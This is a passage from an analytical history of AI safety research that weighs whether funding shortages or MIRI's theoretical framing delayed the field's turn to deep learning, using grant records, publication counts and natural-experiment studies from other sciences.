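Open Philanthropy was also concerned that MIRI's staff had very little hands-on experience of machine learning, apart from one recent recruit, Jessica Taylor. The foundation believed that safety research worked best in close contact with the latest machine learning research. MIRI's framing therefore affected its income through both the funder's opinion of its papers and the kind of people it had hired.

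MIRI's reputation may have been a third route. The foundation believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with MIRI. It gave no figures, and other things may have put those researchers off. But if the foundation was right, MIRI caused some of the dismissal, so we can't treat it simply as an outside force.

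### Dewey's account of the disagreement

In 2017 Dewey explained his view of "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations that included all five results. This work aims for a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, without considering efficiency.

In Dewey's reconstruction, MIRI argued that people may be unable to intervene once an AI system becomes capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how the system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so designers should develop such an account first. Dewey agreed that the existing theories were unsatisfying and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's mathematics would apply to the systems people were going to build.

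His main evidence was that he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a working AI system. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for. He also gave great weight to the advisers' opinions, which he called probably his biggest single piece of evidence about how AI researchers saw the programme.

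Dewey estimated about a 20 percent chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build safe AI, if researchers did little other safety work. He lowered the estimate to about 10 percent once he accounted for the alternatives. His preferred alternative, which owed much to Christiano, was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought such systems might not need a perfect model of human values, because even a rough one would lead them to consult people and not manipulate them.

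Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied that seemingly small decisions early in a design can make a system extremely hard to align. His example was the programming language C. In the early 1970s its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length, and the choice was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares also corrected Dewey's emphasis on catastrophe. He thought a seriously flawed design would most likely fail to work. He also thought it likely that its developers would see that it was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

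Soares and Dewey both wanted to understand AI systems before trusting them. They disagreed about whether that required a theory of ideal reasoning, or whether people could learn enough by training and studying systems like existing ones. This disagreement was about framing, but it also involved a forecast, because much of Dewey's remaining confidence in MIRI's approach came from the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike current machine learning. A funder who expected neural networks to stall could have shared Dewey's standards and still given MIRI more. So the smaller grant reflects expectations about deep learning as well as framing.

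Dewey weighed more than his 10 percent figure when considering how much to give. He wanted some of this research to continue because few others would fund it, and MIRI could use new money immediately. But the work attracted few AI researchers, so it would do less to build up the field. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to test whether its approach was more useful than it appeared, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

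Others could share many of these doubts and decide differently. One donor who did not fully endorse MIRI's approach gave to it at the end of 2016 because safety work closer to mainstream AI was growing quickly and seemed to need people more than money. Open Philanthropy itself made MIRI a much larger grant in 2017, after an expert reviewer thought highly of the finished paper on logical induction. That paper was part of the agent foundations programme, so MIRI did not have to abandon its framing to get the grant.

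### Hiring people with the right taste

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) explained how MIRI's research had limited its hiring. Until recently, he wrote, MIRI had only known how to speed up its work with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". It had also required an "extremely close fit" in research taste, roughly a person's sense of which questions are worth asking and what would count as an answer.

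These requirements followed from the agenda. Someone who could train a large network had no obvious way to help with a proof about logical uncertainty, and a good mathematician who found the problem dull would not have been much more useful.

An agenda like this also attracts people who already agree with it. Readers who like the problems attend a workshop or apply for a fellowship, staff choose those whose taste is closest to their own, and the newcomers help judge the next applicants. Soares warned that readers who weren't excited by logical induction or functional decision theory (MIRI's account of how an agent should choose) probably wouldn't be excited by MIRI's newer work either. He wrote that many of his colleagues had arrived with a taste for foundations. Many had studied physics, and those who programmed tended to be interested in formal logic, probability or type theory.

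By 2018 MIRI's recruitment involved more people than a few friends of the institute. MIRI took six interns and 30 summer fellows that year, and it recommended those programmes especially to mathematical applicants interested in agent foundations. It also helped to run workshops for computer scientists, which admitted only people whom one recruiter judged likely to meet MIRI's technical standard for hiring. Applicants needed taste and ability, but not a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience.

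People's tastes could also change through contact with MIRI. Soares observed that many who found its outlook compelling had first thought it weird, silly or wrong, and changed their minds after months or years. If MIRI's researchers all valued foundations in 2018, we couldn't tell from that alone how many MIRI had selected for their views and how many it had persuaded. A survey of applicants before they arrived, including those MIRI rejected, would separate the two.

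The same difficulty affects any measure of staff shortage. After a year of generous donations, MIRI (2017) announced that it could expand its research team quickly "if we can find suitable hires". An unfilled post would look like a shortage of people, but how many people are suitable depends on what the group wants them to do. When MIRI began building software to test its ideas, it could use engineers from a variety of backgrounds, even though the world's supply of engineers had not suddenly increased.

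Soares gave this explanation in a notice recruiting engineers, so he had a reason to stress how much the requirements had relaxed. He also gave no numbers for earlier applications. Skilled machine learning researchers might have turned MIRI down even if it had wanted them. His statement is good evidence that MIRI's framing narrowed its search, but it doesn't show how many machine learning researchers a wider search would have found.

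### Did small budgets make theory attractive?

In 2015 MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to GiveWell. MIRI may have learned to value the kind of work it could afford on that budget.

If so, the prospect of more money should have changed its plans. During the 2016 review, Soares said that with $3–4 million a year MIRI would employ nine core researchers and four to eight supporting researchers, along with staff for operations, fundraising and security. Any further money would go to prizes for open technical questions in AI safety, on which MIRI hoped to spend $5 million. The plan, as Open Philanthropy reported it, did not include a computing cluster or a laboratory for experiments.

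This suggests that MIRI did not stick to theory in 2016 to save money. It is weaker evidence about 2013, because people who had spent three years hiring mathematicians might by then have preferred mathematics even if they had first chosen it to save money. Some of the extra researchers might also have joined the machine learning agenda that MIRI had just announced. To show that a lack of money shaped MIRI's ideas, we would need a record of somebody favouring experiments, dropping them because of the cost and only later deciding that theory was better. The 2013 discussions are evidence against this, since Yudkowsky objected to the experiments themselves.

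More money did affect MIRI's later work. In 2018 Soares cited MIRI's financial success as one reason it could approach its problems from new directions. At least one of these directions drew heavily on ideas he had been considering in 2015, so the money helped him act on ideas he already had.

Funding also made MIRI less dependent on outside opinion. The institute decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares expected this to make fundraising harder, because donors would see less of the work, and wrote that such drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years before. The policy now seemed workable partly because money had become less of a constraint. In this case, donations made it easier for researchers to follow their own preferences rather than their funders'.

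### Did funders change what counted as safety research?

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a financial reason to move towards machine learning. The foundation planned a more thorough reassessment after two years. Before renewing the grant, it would probably want to see a stronger case for agent foundations, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

But MIRI had announced that agenda in May 2016, before the foundation set these terms, and the foundation counted the announcement as a reason to give. MIRI's staff had been talking to the foundation for years and could easily have guessed what it would like, so the hope of money may plausibly have influenced the agenda. But this is an inference. Neither the foundation, in explaining the grant, nor Soares, in his 2018 account, attributes the new agenda to that hope.

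Campos and Schiff make a broader version of the claim in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They describe a shift of power in 2015 and 2016 from the circle around MIRI to people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. The newcomers thought AI safety was more tractable and expected AI to advance more gradually, so they saw more value in learning from existing systems. In Campos and Schiff's view, the money that followed let Open Philanthropy "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels", including fellowships, conferences and new organizations.

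The order of events supports part of this. Amodei and Steinhardt had recommended machine learning topics by August 2015, and Open Philanthropy's AI programme began in 2016. It took its preferences partly from machine learning researchers and had the money to spread them. Its grants could change the typical view in the field without changing anybody's mind. If a foundation pays for ten new researchers who want to study neural networks, the average safety researcher becomes friendlier to deep learning even if every theorist keeps the same views. To find out whether funding also changed the theorists' minds, we would have to track the same people's views over time.

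In their 2024 paper, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues study how such a community keeps itself going by looking at web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups have become one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. Their opening example is a computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety research that other members post.

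Their account fits MIRI's hiring well, because there too the people who set the problems taught newcomers which ones mattered. It also helps explain how money could shape ideas without any funder dictating results. A prize pays outsiders to work on a question the organizers have chosen. If MIRI had raised the $5 million it wanted for prizes, it could have rewarded people for adopting its framing without hiring them.

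Ahmed and colleagues' work is less useful for explaining how the delay began. They ask how the community develops and maintains itself, and their main example of a large influx of money is the FTX Future Fund of 2022, which came well after the turn. Their findings make it plausible that rich funders strengthened certain standards in the 2020s, but don't show whether MIRI would have chosen experiments in 2013 if it had had more money. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 dataset of events in the field, also finds that funding and research "almost never arrive together", so we shouldn't assume that research generally follows grants.

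### What a shortage in 2016 measures

MIRI expected $1.6–2 million from other sources in 2016. The $500,000 grant raised that to $2.1–2.5 million, while the rejected option would have raised it to $3.1–3.5 million a year. Open Philanthropy thought the larger sum would have let MIRI stop prioritizing fundraising and expand its core staff as fast as it could. MIRI was therefore short of money in 2016 partly because of its framing. A historian who treats its income that year as an independent cause will attribute some of the framing's effect to resources.

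We can't attribute the whole missing $1 million a year to framing. The foundation also thought that MIRI had made limited progress on its own terms, and the advisers' view of MIRI's relevance depended partly on a forecast about deep learning. The money also wouldn't all have gone to deep learning research. If MIRI had divided the four to six new researchers as it planned to divide its research time, two or three would have worked on machine learning. MIRI therefore probably lost at least as much theoretical research as machine learning research.

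It helps to record the reason for each shortage as well as its size, because a donor's dislike of a group's research direction is a different cause from a donor's lack of money. A 2016 review can't have caused MIRI's small budget in 2013, although earlier donors may have had similar doubts.

The funder's framing matters as much as the group's, because it affects whether the group's framing raises or lowers its funding. MIRI's work on agent foundations led Open Philanthropy to give it less money in 2016, but a donor who shared Yudkowsky's view of AI might have given more because of that work.

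## When the research changed and when the money arrived

If a shortage of money held AI safety back, research on deep learning should have grown after the money came, with a delay while groups hired people and ran experiments. If framing held it back, the research should have changed soon after researchers' ideas did, even without new funds. Comparing when the research changed with when the money arrived can therefore test the two explanations, provided that nothing else important changed in the same years.

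### How long a grant takes to become research

Open Philanthropy often needed months to finalize and announce a grant it had already decided to recommend, as Karnofsky notes in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*. Recipients then had to find people, who needed time to do the work.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar, estimates what the field spent each year. Farquhar assumed that researchers with 2015 grants from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, spent none of the money that year and 37 percent of it in 2016. They published more than 40 academic works in the year and a half after the awards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017). New centres take longer to spend their grants. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.56 million to start the Center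 for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but Farquhar's data table lists the centre's spending as only about $50,000 that year and perhaps $500,000 in 2017.

We should expect a year or two between a grant and most of the experiments it pays for. Someone who already has a suitable job can respond to a new idea within months, but a mathematician who decides to study neural networks may need two years to learn how, so a long delay fits either explanation. A short delay is more informative, because a paper that appears three months after a grant mostly reflects work that other money supported.

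### Five dates for the turn

The date of the turn depends on what we count.

| Measure | Date | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| First influential paper | June 2016 | It proposed experiments but reported none |
| First dedicated team | Late 2016 | Individual researchers had started earlier |
| Share of technical safety spending | Gradual rise from 2015 | Company spending is largely guesswork |
| Share of recorded events | 2020–2021 | Few early events and uneven collection |
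| Growth in safety papers | Largest jump in 2023 | More papers need not mean different research |

Olah (2016) announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on Google's research blog, in a post titled *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and described most previous discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". June 2016 is a good date for a public change in what some researchers wanted to do. A good date for experimental results is a year later, when *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* appeared.

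Farquhar thought Google DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had just arrived. He put OpenAI and Google Brain at between 0.5 and 1.5.

His data table also allows a rough estimate of the turn to deep learning as a share of spending. It labels some projects as deep reinforcement learning, which trains deep networks by reward, and MIRI's main programme as logic. Deep reinforcement learning projects accounted for none of the technical safety spending in 2014, 30 percent in 2015, 35 percent in 2016 and a forecast 46 percent in 2017.

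These percentages are less exact than they look. Farquhar based the company figures on conversations and an assumed cost of $300,000 per researcher. He allowed $1 million for DeepMind's team in 2016, enough to pay more than three people for the whole year, although most of the team joined at the end of it. Company salaries also inflate the share. Farquhar warns that a poorly funded researcher who moved from a non-profit to OpenAI might cost ten times as much without doing ten times as much research. In the other direction, the table counts all of MIRI's main budget as logic, even though MIRI planned in 2016 to give half its research time to machine learning.

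### What the genealogy dataset counts

The genealogy dataset of July 2026 is the most ambitious attempt to chart the whole change. It lists 323 events, such as foundings, publications, grants and public statements, involving 129 organizations and people between 2005 and June 2026. The category "foundations and strategy" includes agent foundations, forecasting, research on how machines could learn human values, and philosophical work on global risks. It falls from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rises to about 60 percent.

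The direction of the change is believable, but the first figure, 67 percent, is only six of the dataset's nine events for 2005–2013. Also, every event before 2013 is the founding of an organization, while foundings are only about 28 percent of events in the last period, and the rest include papers, grants and government commitments. Comparing the periods therefore partly means comparing why people started institutes with what later papers and laws were about.

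Growth in other areas would also have reduced the share of foundations and strategy, even if every theorist had carried on as before. Governance, meaning work on laws, policies and institutions for AI, grew to include several summits and new laws, and it makes up 26 of the 82 events other than grants in 2024–2026.

The periods are too broad to show when the turn happened. One runs from 2014 to 2019, with *Concrete Problems* in the middle. The compiler places the move to working with real models in 2020 and 2021, when interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and AI control (the search for ways to use a model safely even if it has harmful aims) first appear in the data. The turn came after all the early grants if we use the compiler's dates, but before nearly all of them if we date it from *Concrete Problems*.

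The compiler also took much of the recent detail directly from primary sources but relied more on retrospective accounts for the early years, and warns that the number of events reflects how much people recorded, not how much happened. So a workshop in 2012 was less likely to be included in the table than a similar one in 2024.

The dataset's keyword counts of papers have different faults. A search for "interpretability" brought in so much ordinary machine learning research that the compiler dropped the bare word, which cut the count severalfold. A search for "agent foundations" finds almost nothing before 2024, because the term is younger than the research. Anyone who dated the field by these keywords alone might conclude that agent foundations came after experiments on large models. The compiler's cleaner count, which includes each safety paper once, rises from 351 papers in 2021 to 3,813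 in 2025, but those years come well after the period in dispute.

### Other counts of papers and people

The best candidate for an independent check on the dataset is Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), which covers research on the safety of transformative AI. They asked safety organizations for lists of their work and searched existing reviews. They aimed for near-complete coverage only of formal papers that those organizations produced from 2016 to 2020, about 360 items, because many organizations lacked full records for earlier years. The well-covered part of the bibliography therefore begins in the year of the turn, with no earlier period for comparison.

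It also puts agent foundations and work on neural networks under "technical safety", so the published totals can't show a move from one to the other. Someone could reclassify the papers one by one to look for such a move.

The totals are hard to interpret even for recent years. Safety organizations produced 73 formal technical papers in 2019 and only 50 in 2020, a drop the database's compilers couldn't explain. Blog posts rose from 125 to 161 over the same period. Some 2020 papers had probably not been added to the database yet. Other papers had misleading dates because the database used the date of formal publication once a paper had one. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper co-written by Soares, was available by 2017 but counts as work from 2020. When dates can be off by three years, we can't use a bibliography to determine whether a paper came before or after a grant.

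Researchers also disagree about which papers to count. Riedel and Deibel excluded work that people would probably have done without any concern about transformative AI. Jacob Steinhardt objected that they left out important research on robust neural networks while including similar papers from DeepMind. Selecting papers by motive suits a study of the AI safety community, but readers often have to guess the motive from the author's employer.

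Other counts measure how much safety research there is, but the turn is a change in what safety researchers study, and the field could have grown much larger without one. Some of these counts also begin later. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* starts four years after *Concrete Problems*. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* finds nine safety papers at major machine learning conferences in 2019, its first year, and 954 in 2026. Safety organizations or funders had supported five of the nine, but only 150 of the 954. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a group that tracks research worldwide, reports an especially big jump in safety research in 2023. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical safety staff doubled from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025.

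### Checking the money

Farquhar estimated that organizations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines together spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. In 2014 nearly all the money went through MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

Grants grew faster. The genealogy dataset gives Open Philanthropy's annual totals for technical safety as $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. (The match with Farquhar's 2016 figure is misleading, since his is an estimate of what everybody spent and the other is what one foundation awarded.)

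We can compare these totals with two other records. The GitHub user riceissa (2017) published a list of the foundation's grants up to August 2017, with a month for each. Karnofsky gave the foundation's own totals in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* and again a year later.

| Open Philanthropy's AI grants, in millions of dollars | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genealogy dataset | 1.19 | 6.56 | 43.2 |
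| riceissa's list | 1.19 | 6.55 | 35.96 (to August) |
| Karnofsky's annual reviews | – | about 11 | about 40 |
| Genealogy dataset without OpenAI | 1.19 | 6.56 | 13.2 |
| Karnofsky's reviews without OpenAI | – | about 11 | about 10 |

Two grants that were dated to different years account for nearly all of the gap in 2016 and most of the gap in 2017. Karnofsky counted $2.4 million for a deep learning laboratory in Montreal and about $2 million for the Future of Humanity Institute in 2016, because staff had recommended both that year. The list dates the Montreal grant to July 2017 and the Future of Humanity Institute grant to March 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) also gives March 2017 as the award date.

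In March 2017 OpenAI received $30 million, about three quarters of the foundation's AI giving that year. The foundation's other AI funding doubled between 2016 and 2017 if we date grants by when they were awarded, but stayed roughly level if we date them by the year they were recommended. An analyst could therefore find a funding shock in 2017 or not, depending on which date they use.

These totals also cover more than technical safety. The list's AI grants include $1.54 million for the law school at the University of California, Los Angeles, and $199,000 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Open Philanthropy's total understates the money available in 2015 because it wasn't the only donor. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* explains that Open Philanthropy's grant that year supported the first round of a $10 million programme that Elon Musk funded.

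### Did "Concrete Problems" come before the money?

The paper came before most of the money. By the end of May 2016, Open Philanthropy had made one AI grant, worth less than 3 percent of the AI funding it would give by August 2017, or about 9 percent if OpenAI is excluded. More than nine tenths of the 2016 money on riceissa's list dates from August, two months after the paper. A chart of annual totals doesn't show this order because the paper and those grants fall in the same year.

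Companies employed four of the six authors. Steinhardt and Christiano were at universities, and we can't tell from their affiliations who paid for their time. The paper also needed little money beyond salaries, because it reviewed earlier work and proposed experiments without running them.

This is fairly good evidence that the first influential agenda did not depend on large philanthropic grants. It is much weaker evidence against the resource explanation as a whole. Google and OpenAI had supplied qualified colleagues, computers and paid time, which a small non-profit lacked. Farquhar estimates that companies spent $700,000 on technical safety in 2015, before most of the philanthropy arrived.

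The paper's date is also some evidence against a simple version of the framing explanation. Amodei and Steinhardt were already arguing against MIRI's approach in October 2013. If a different picture of AI had been enough, they might have published such an agenda in 2014. They took more than two and a half years, during which Amodei joined Google Brain and the technology improved. They may have been busy with other research, but the delay fits the view that new ideas needed good laboratories or more capable systems to have much effect.

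The 2017 results don't look like a simple effect of grants either. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* three months after OpenAI's $30 million award. They must have done most of the work before that money could have paid for it.

### People can act on money before it arrives

A paper published before a grant may still have been influenced by the prospect of funding. On 29 April 2016, less than two months before *Concrete Problems* appeared, Open Philanthropy published its plans for the year, which made AI risk a "major priority" but did not promise a large amount of giving. The announcement probably came too late to prompt the paper, but two of its authors, Amodei and Steinhardt, had known about the foundation's interest for longer, having advised on its 2015 overview of AI risk.

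When Amodei and colleagues published the paper, Karnofsky welcomed it on the foundation's blog and called four of them "friends and technical advisors". He recommended it as a guide to the research the foundation would be most excited to fund. So they may have expected support for such work, and the paper may have encouraged the foundation to give more. We can't tell from the dates of the paper and the grants how strong either influence was.

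Funders may also have followed particular researchers. Amodei had moved to OpenAI by August 2016, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transcript Concrete Problems AI Safety Dario Amodei Seth Baum* (2016), and OpenAI received its grant seven months later. A funder who trusts a researcher because of earlier work may support whatever that researcher does next, and the grant would then come after the research that attracted it.

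Award dates can also mislead because a funder may decide on a grant months earlier. Open Philanthropy recommended the Montreal grant in 2016, but the list dates it to July 2017. A laboratory that knows a grant is likely can begin recruiting during those months. If we count funding from the award date, the laboratory's new research will seem to have begun without the money.

### Too much happened between 2015 and 2017

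A before-and-after comparison subtracts the amount of deep learning research before an event from the amount afterwards. The difference combines the effect of that event with the effects of everything else that changed. A lot changed in these years, so the difference is harder to interpret than it would be in a quieter period.

| Month | Event | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy makes its first AI grant | Money |
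| December 2015 | OpenAI starts | Money, staff, computing power, ideas |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo defeats Lee Sedol | Forecasts, ideas, donors' interest |
| April 2016 | Open Philanthropy announces its AI priority | Expectations of money |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems* appears | Ideas, donors' interest |
| August 2016 | Grants to MIRI and the new Berkeley centre | Money, staff |
| March 2017 | OpenAI receives $30 million | Money |

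AlphaGo was DeepMind's program for playing Go, a board game that had long been hard for computers. It combined deep networks with a search through possible moves and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Amodei and colleagues cite Go among the recent advances that made accidents in machine learning worth studying.

After the match, researchers and donors who had expected neural networks to stall had reason to reconsider. Some people in AI safety also began to expect advanced AI sooner, which made research on existing methods look more useful and funding more urgent. Such research and funding would therefore have risen together in 2016 even if grants had no effect on research.

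OpenAI's founding is even harder to classify. It gave safety researchers a new employer with computing power and colleagues who trained large networks. It also brought together people who thought the way to make AI safe was to build it. Timelines Wiki lists its founding as one sign that AI safety was becoming mainstream, after a year in which *Superintelligence* appeared and the Future of Life Institute began work. Each of these events changed both money and ideas.

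### Why an event study has too few events

Economists often improve on a before-and-after comparison with an event study. They line groups up by the month each received its grant instead of by calendar month. In a simple version,

a group's research = its usual level + changes that affect every group that month + the effect of being k months from its grant,

where k is negative before the grant and positive afterwards. If groups received money at different times, or some received none, the method can separate AlphaGo from the grants, because AlphaGo reached every group in March 2016. The estimates for the months before a grant provide a check. They should be close to zero unless groups acted early or the donor chose groups that were already changing.

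This assumes that AlphaGo affected funded and unfunded groups equally, which is probably false. Groups with machine learning staff could respond to the match with experiments, and Open Philanthropy preferred to fund such groups.

Hardly any of the eleven recipients under AI risk on riceissa's list are suitable cases, either. The Berkeley centre was new, so it had no earlier research to compare. OpenAI and the Montreal laboratory already worked on deep learning, so they could not have turned to it. Most of the others did law, strategy or publishing, or passed money on. That leaves MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute as established safety groups whose research might have moved towards deep learning because of a grant, but MIRI had announced its machine learning agenda before its grant arrived.

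Most of the money on the list went to organizations that already studied deep learning or could hire people who did. This fits the idea that grants shifted the field's overall research toward deep learning without changing theorists' minds.

### When money and research part company

The genealogy dataset compares each subject's grants with its number of papers. Interpretability received roughly $1 million in grants and has about 37 times as many papers as the field's average would predict for that amount. Governance received more grant money than its number of papers would predict. If subjects can grow with as little funding as interpretability had, money may never have been the main obstacle.

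Much of this gap may come from what the dataset leaves out. Anthropic and other companies fund a lot of interpretability research from their own budgets, and universities fund some too, but this spending doesn't appear as grants. The dataset also includes $83.6 million in grants that can't be assigned to a particular subject, and a grant for a group's general costs may support several. So a subject can appear underfunded in the grant records while its researchers have good salaries and more computing power than charities could buy.

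The comparison also understates what grants for agent foundations produced, partly because keyword searches miss papers on the subject and partly because MIRI later kept most of its results private. For AI control, grants began in 2021, before the number of papers rose, as we would expect if resources had been the constraint. But funders may have chosen the subject because researchers had already shown them promising ideas. To find out, we would need the dates of the proposals, including those that funders rejected.

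## Natural experiments with research funding

We can't learn much about the effect of money from a grant if the donor chose a group that was already changing. A natural experiment avoids this problem because the group's income changes for reasons unrelated to its research, as it would if the group won a lottery.

The timing of the funding event must be unrelated to the group's research plans, which rules out a grant that rewards a newly announced agenda. The event must also affect research only through the money. A famous prize does not meet this condition, because it also brings the winner admirers and job applicants.

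When an event meets both conditions, the calculation is simple:

effect of an extra dollar = difference in research ÷ difference in money

Suppose a lottery gives $1 million each to 20 of 40 safety groups. Some regular donors stop giving to the winners because they think the winners no longer need them, so the winners end up only $800,000 richer than the losers. If deep learning's share of the winners' work is 4 percentage points higher than its share of the losers' work, an analyst would estimate that each extra million dollars adds 4 / 0.8 = 5 points. But if half of the 4 points came from engineers who joined the winners because of the publicity, money adds only 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 points per million. An analyst who saw only budgets and research would not notice the mistake.

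Nobody has run such a lottery in AI safety, but economists have studied comparable events in other sciences.

### How hard it is to redirect scientists

The US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's biomedical research, sometimes offers grants for work on a topic it chooses. The economist Kyle Myers used these offers to estimate how much money it takes to move scientists away from their usual subjects. The data run from 2002 to 2009, according to the American Council on Science and Health. Myers judged how far a scientist would have to move by comparing the wording of the scientist's earlier abstracts with that of the offer.

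According to the abstract of a 2018 draft, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funds, or about $1 million more a year. Myers (2020) also concludes in the published version, *The Elasticity of Science*, that even a small change of topic requires a substantial amount of funding.

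For comparison, MIRI's entire 2014 budget was $950,000. Biomedical laboratories cost more to run than a few mathematicians, so the same price wouldn't apply to AI safety research. But the result makes it less surprising that modest grants might not change what established researchers work on.

Myers's estimate doesn't show why scientists stay with their current topics. One mathematician might turn down a grant because neural networks seem irrelevant to safety, and another because retraining would take two years. Both would look equally expensive to redirect, although framing holds back the first and a lack of skills the second. NIH may also choose topics that scientists are already starting to find interesting, so the true cost of redirecting them could be higher than Myers estimates.

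Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied a different obstacle, the dominance of a field's leading figure. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), they identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They defined 3,076 narrow subfields by using software to find the articles whose keywords, titles and abstracts most closely matched those of each scientist's recent papers. They compared these with 31,142 subfields in which a similar scientist was still alive.

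After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 percent more, and within five years their extra papers fully made up for the loss. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its main topics but drew on newer research from elsewhere, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

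In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review NIH grant applications, and another three edited journals, so few could have used these positions to block rivals' grants or papers. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they didn't want to challenge an eminent scientist. The increase was largest where the star had been especially accomplished, though they describe this comparison as a correlation, not a causal effect.

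So a dominant person can hold back new approaches without controlling the money. The timing of the deaths was unrelated to research plans, most clearly for the 185 scientists who died suddenly. A scientist with a long illness might have arranged for close colleagues to take over, but the main results hold for both groups. However, NIH awards fell among former co-authors and rose among everyone else, much as papers did, so we can't tell what losing a leading figure would do if everybody's funding stayed the same.

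Yudkowsky's prominence may have kept machine learning researchers out of AI safety, but these findings are limited evidence for that. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. AI safety in 2013 also consisted of a few very small teams. In addition, Amodei and the other newcomers published their agenda in 2016 while MIRI's leaders were still at work, so the turn to deep learning did not have to wait for anyone to leave.

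### The computing gap after 2012

AlexNet's victory surprised most AI researchers, which makes it a possible natural experiment on the importance of computing power. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019, ten of which were about AI. They used the other 47, in areas such as algorithms and mobile computing, to predict how many papers institutions would have published at the AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. Their method, generalized synthetic control, finds trends that the two sets of conferences shared before 2012 and projects them forward.

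| Institutions | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the prediction |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not statistically significant) |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not statistically significant) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

The firms averaged 23 papers per conference per year across the whole sample, so an extra 44.5 is a very large change. Ahmed and Wahed found no such effect when they pretended the shock had come in 2009 or looked at software engineering conferences instead.

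They attribute much of the gap to unequal access to computing power. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because deep learning's success affected research in other ways too. Technology firms had private data and could pay salaries that most universities couldn't match. These firms also worked more with elite universities, which supplied trained scientists. More computing power alone might not have helped a university that had just lost its best researchers to Google.

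The effect on technology firms was small from 2012 to 2014 and grew much larger after 2016. Unequal computing power may therefore help to explain why AI safety charities fell behind companies in the late 2010s, but the gap opened too late to explain MIRI's choice in 2013. The study also gives a reason not to blame framing for every delay, because lower-ranked universities fell behind even though most of their computer scientists presumably had no theory of superintelligence to put them off neural networks.

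### MIRI's cryptocurrency gifts

On 30 May 2017, an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave MIRI $1.01 million. MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) describes the gift as a surprise and the largest the institute had ever received. Two years earlier, Soares (2015) reported that 263 donors had given a total of $631,957 in MIRI's biggest fundraiser up to then.

More donations followed as cryptocurrency prices rose. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists $764,970 from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, $367,575 in Bitcoin from Christian Calderon and $295,899 in Bitcoin from three professional poker players. Cryptocurrency made up about 42 percent of the year's donations. In 2018 a second Ethereum investor gave $1.02 million.

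| Millions of dollars | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI raised | 1.58 | 2.29 | 5.85 | 5.1 |
| MIRI spent | 1.65 | 1.73 | 2.1 | 3.75 |
| Share of donations in cryptocurrency | – | – | 42% | 23% |

(The 2015 spending figure is MIRI's budget. In November 2018 MIRI (2018) expected to spend about $3.5 million that year, but the final total was just over $3.75 million.)

These gifts are the best candidate for a natural experiment during the turn, because cryptocurrency prices don't depend on MIRI's research. Donations rose and fell with the market. Cryptocurrency made up two thirds of the money in the December 2017 fundraiser, according to MIRI (2018). A year later, after prices had fallen sharply, it made up about 6 percent, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019).

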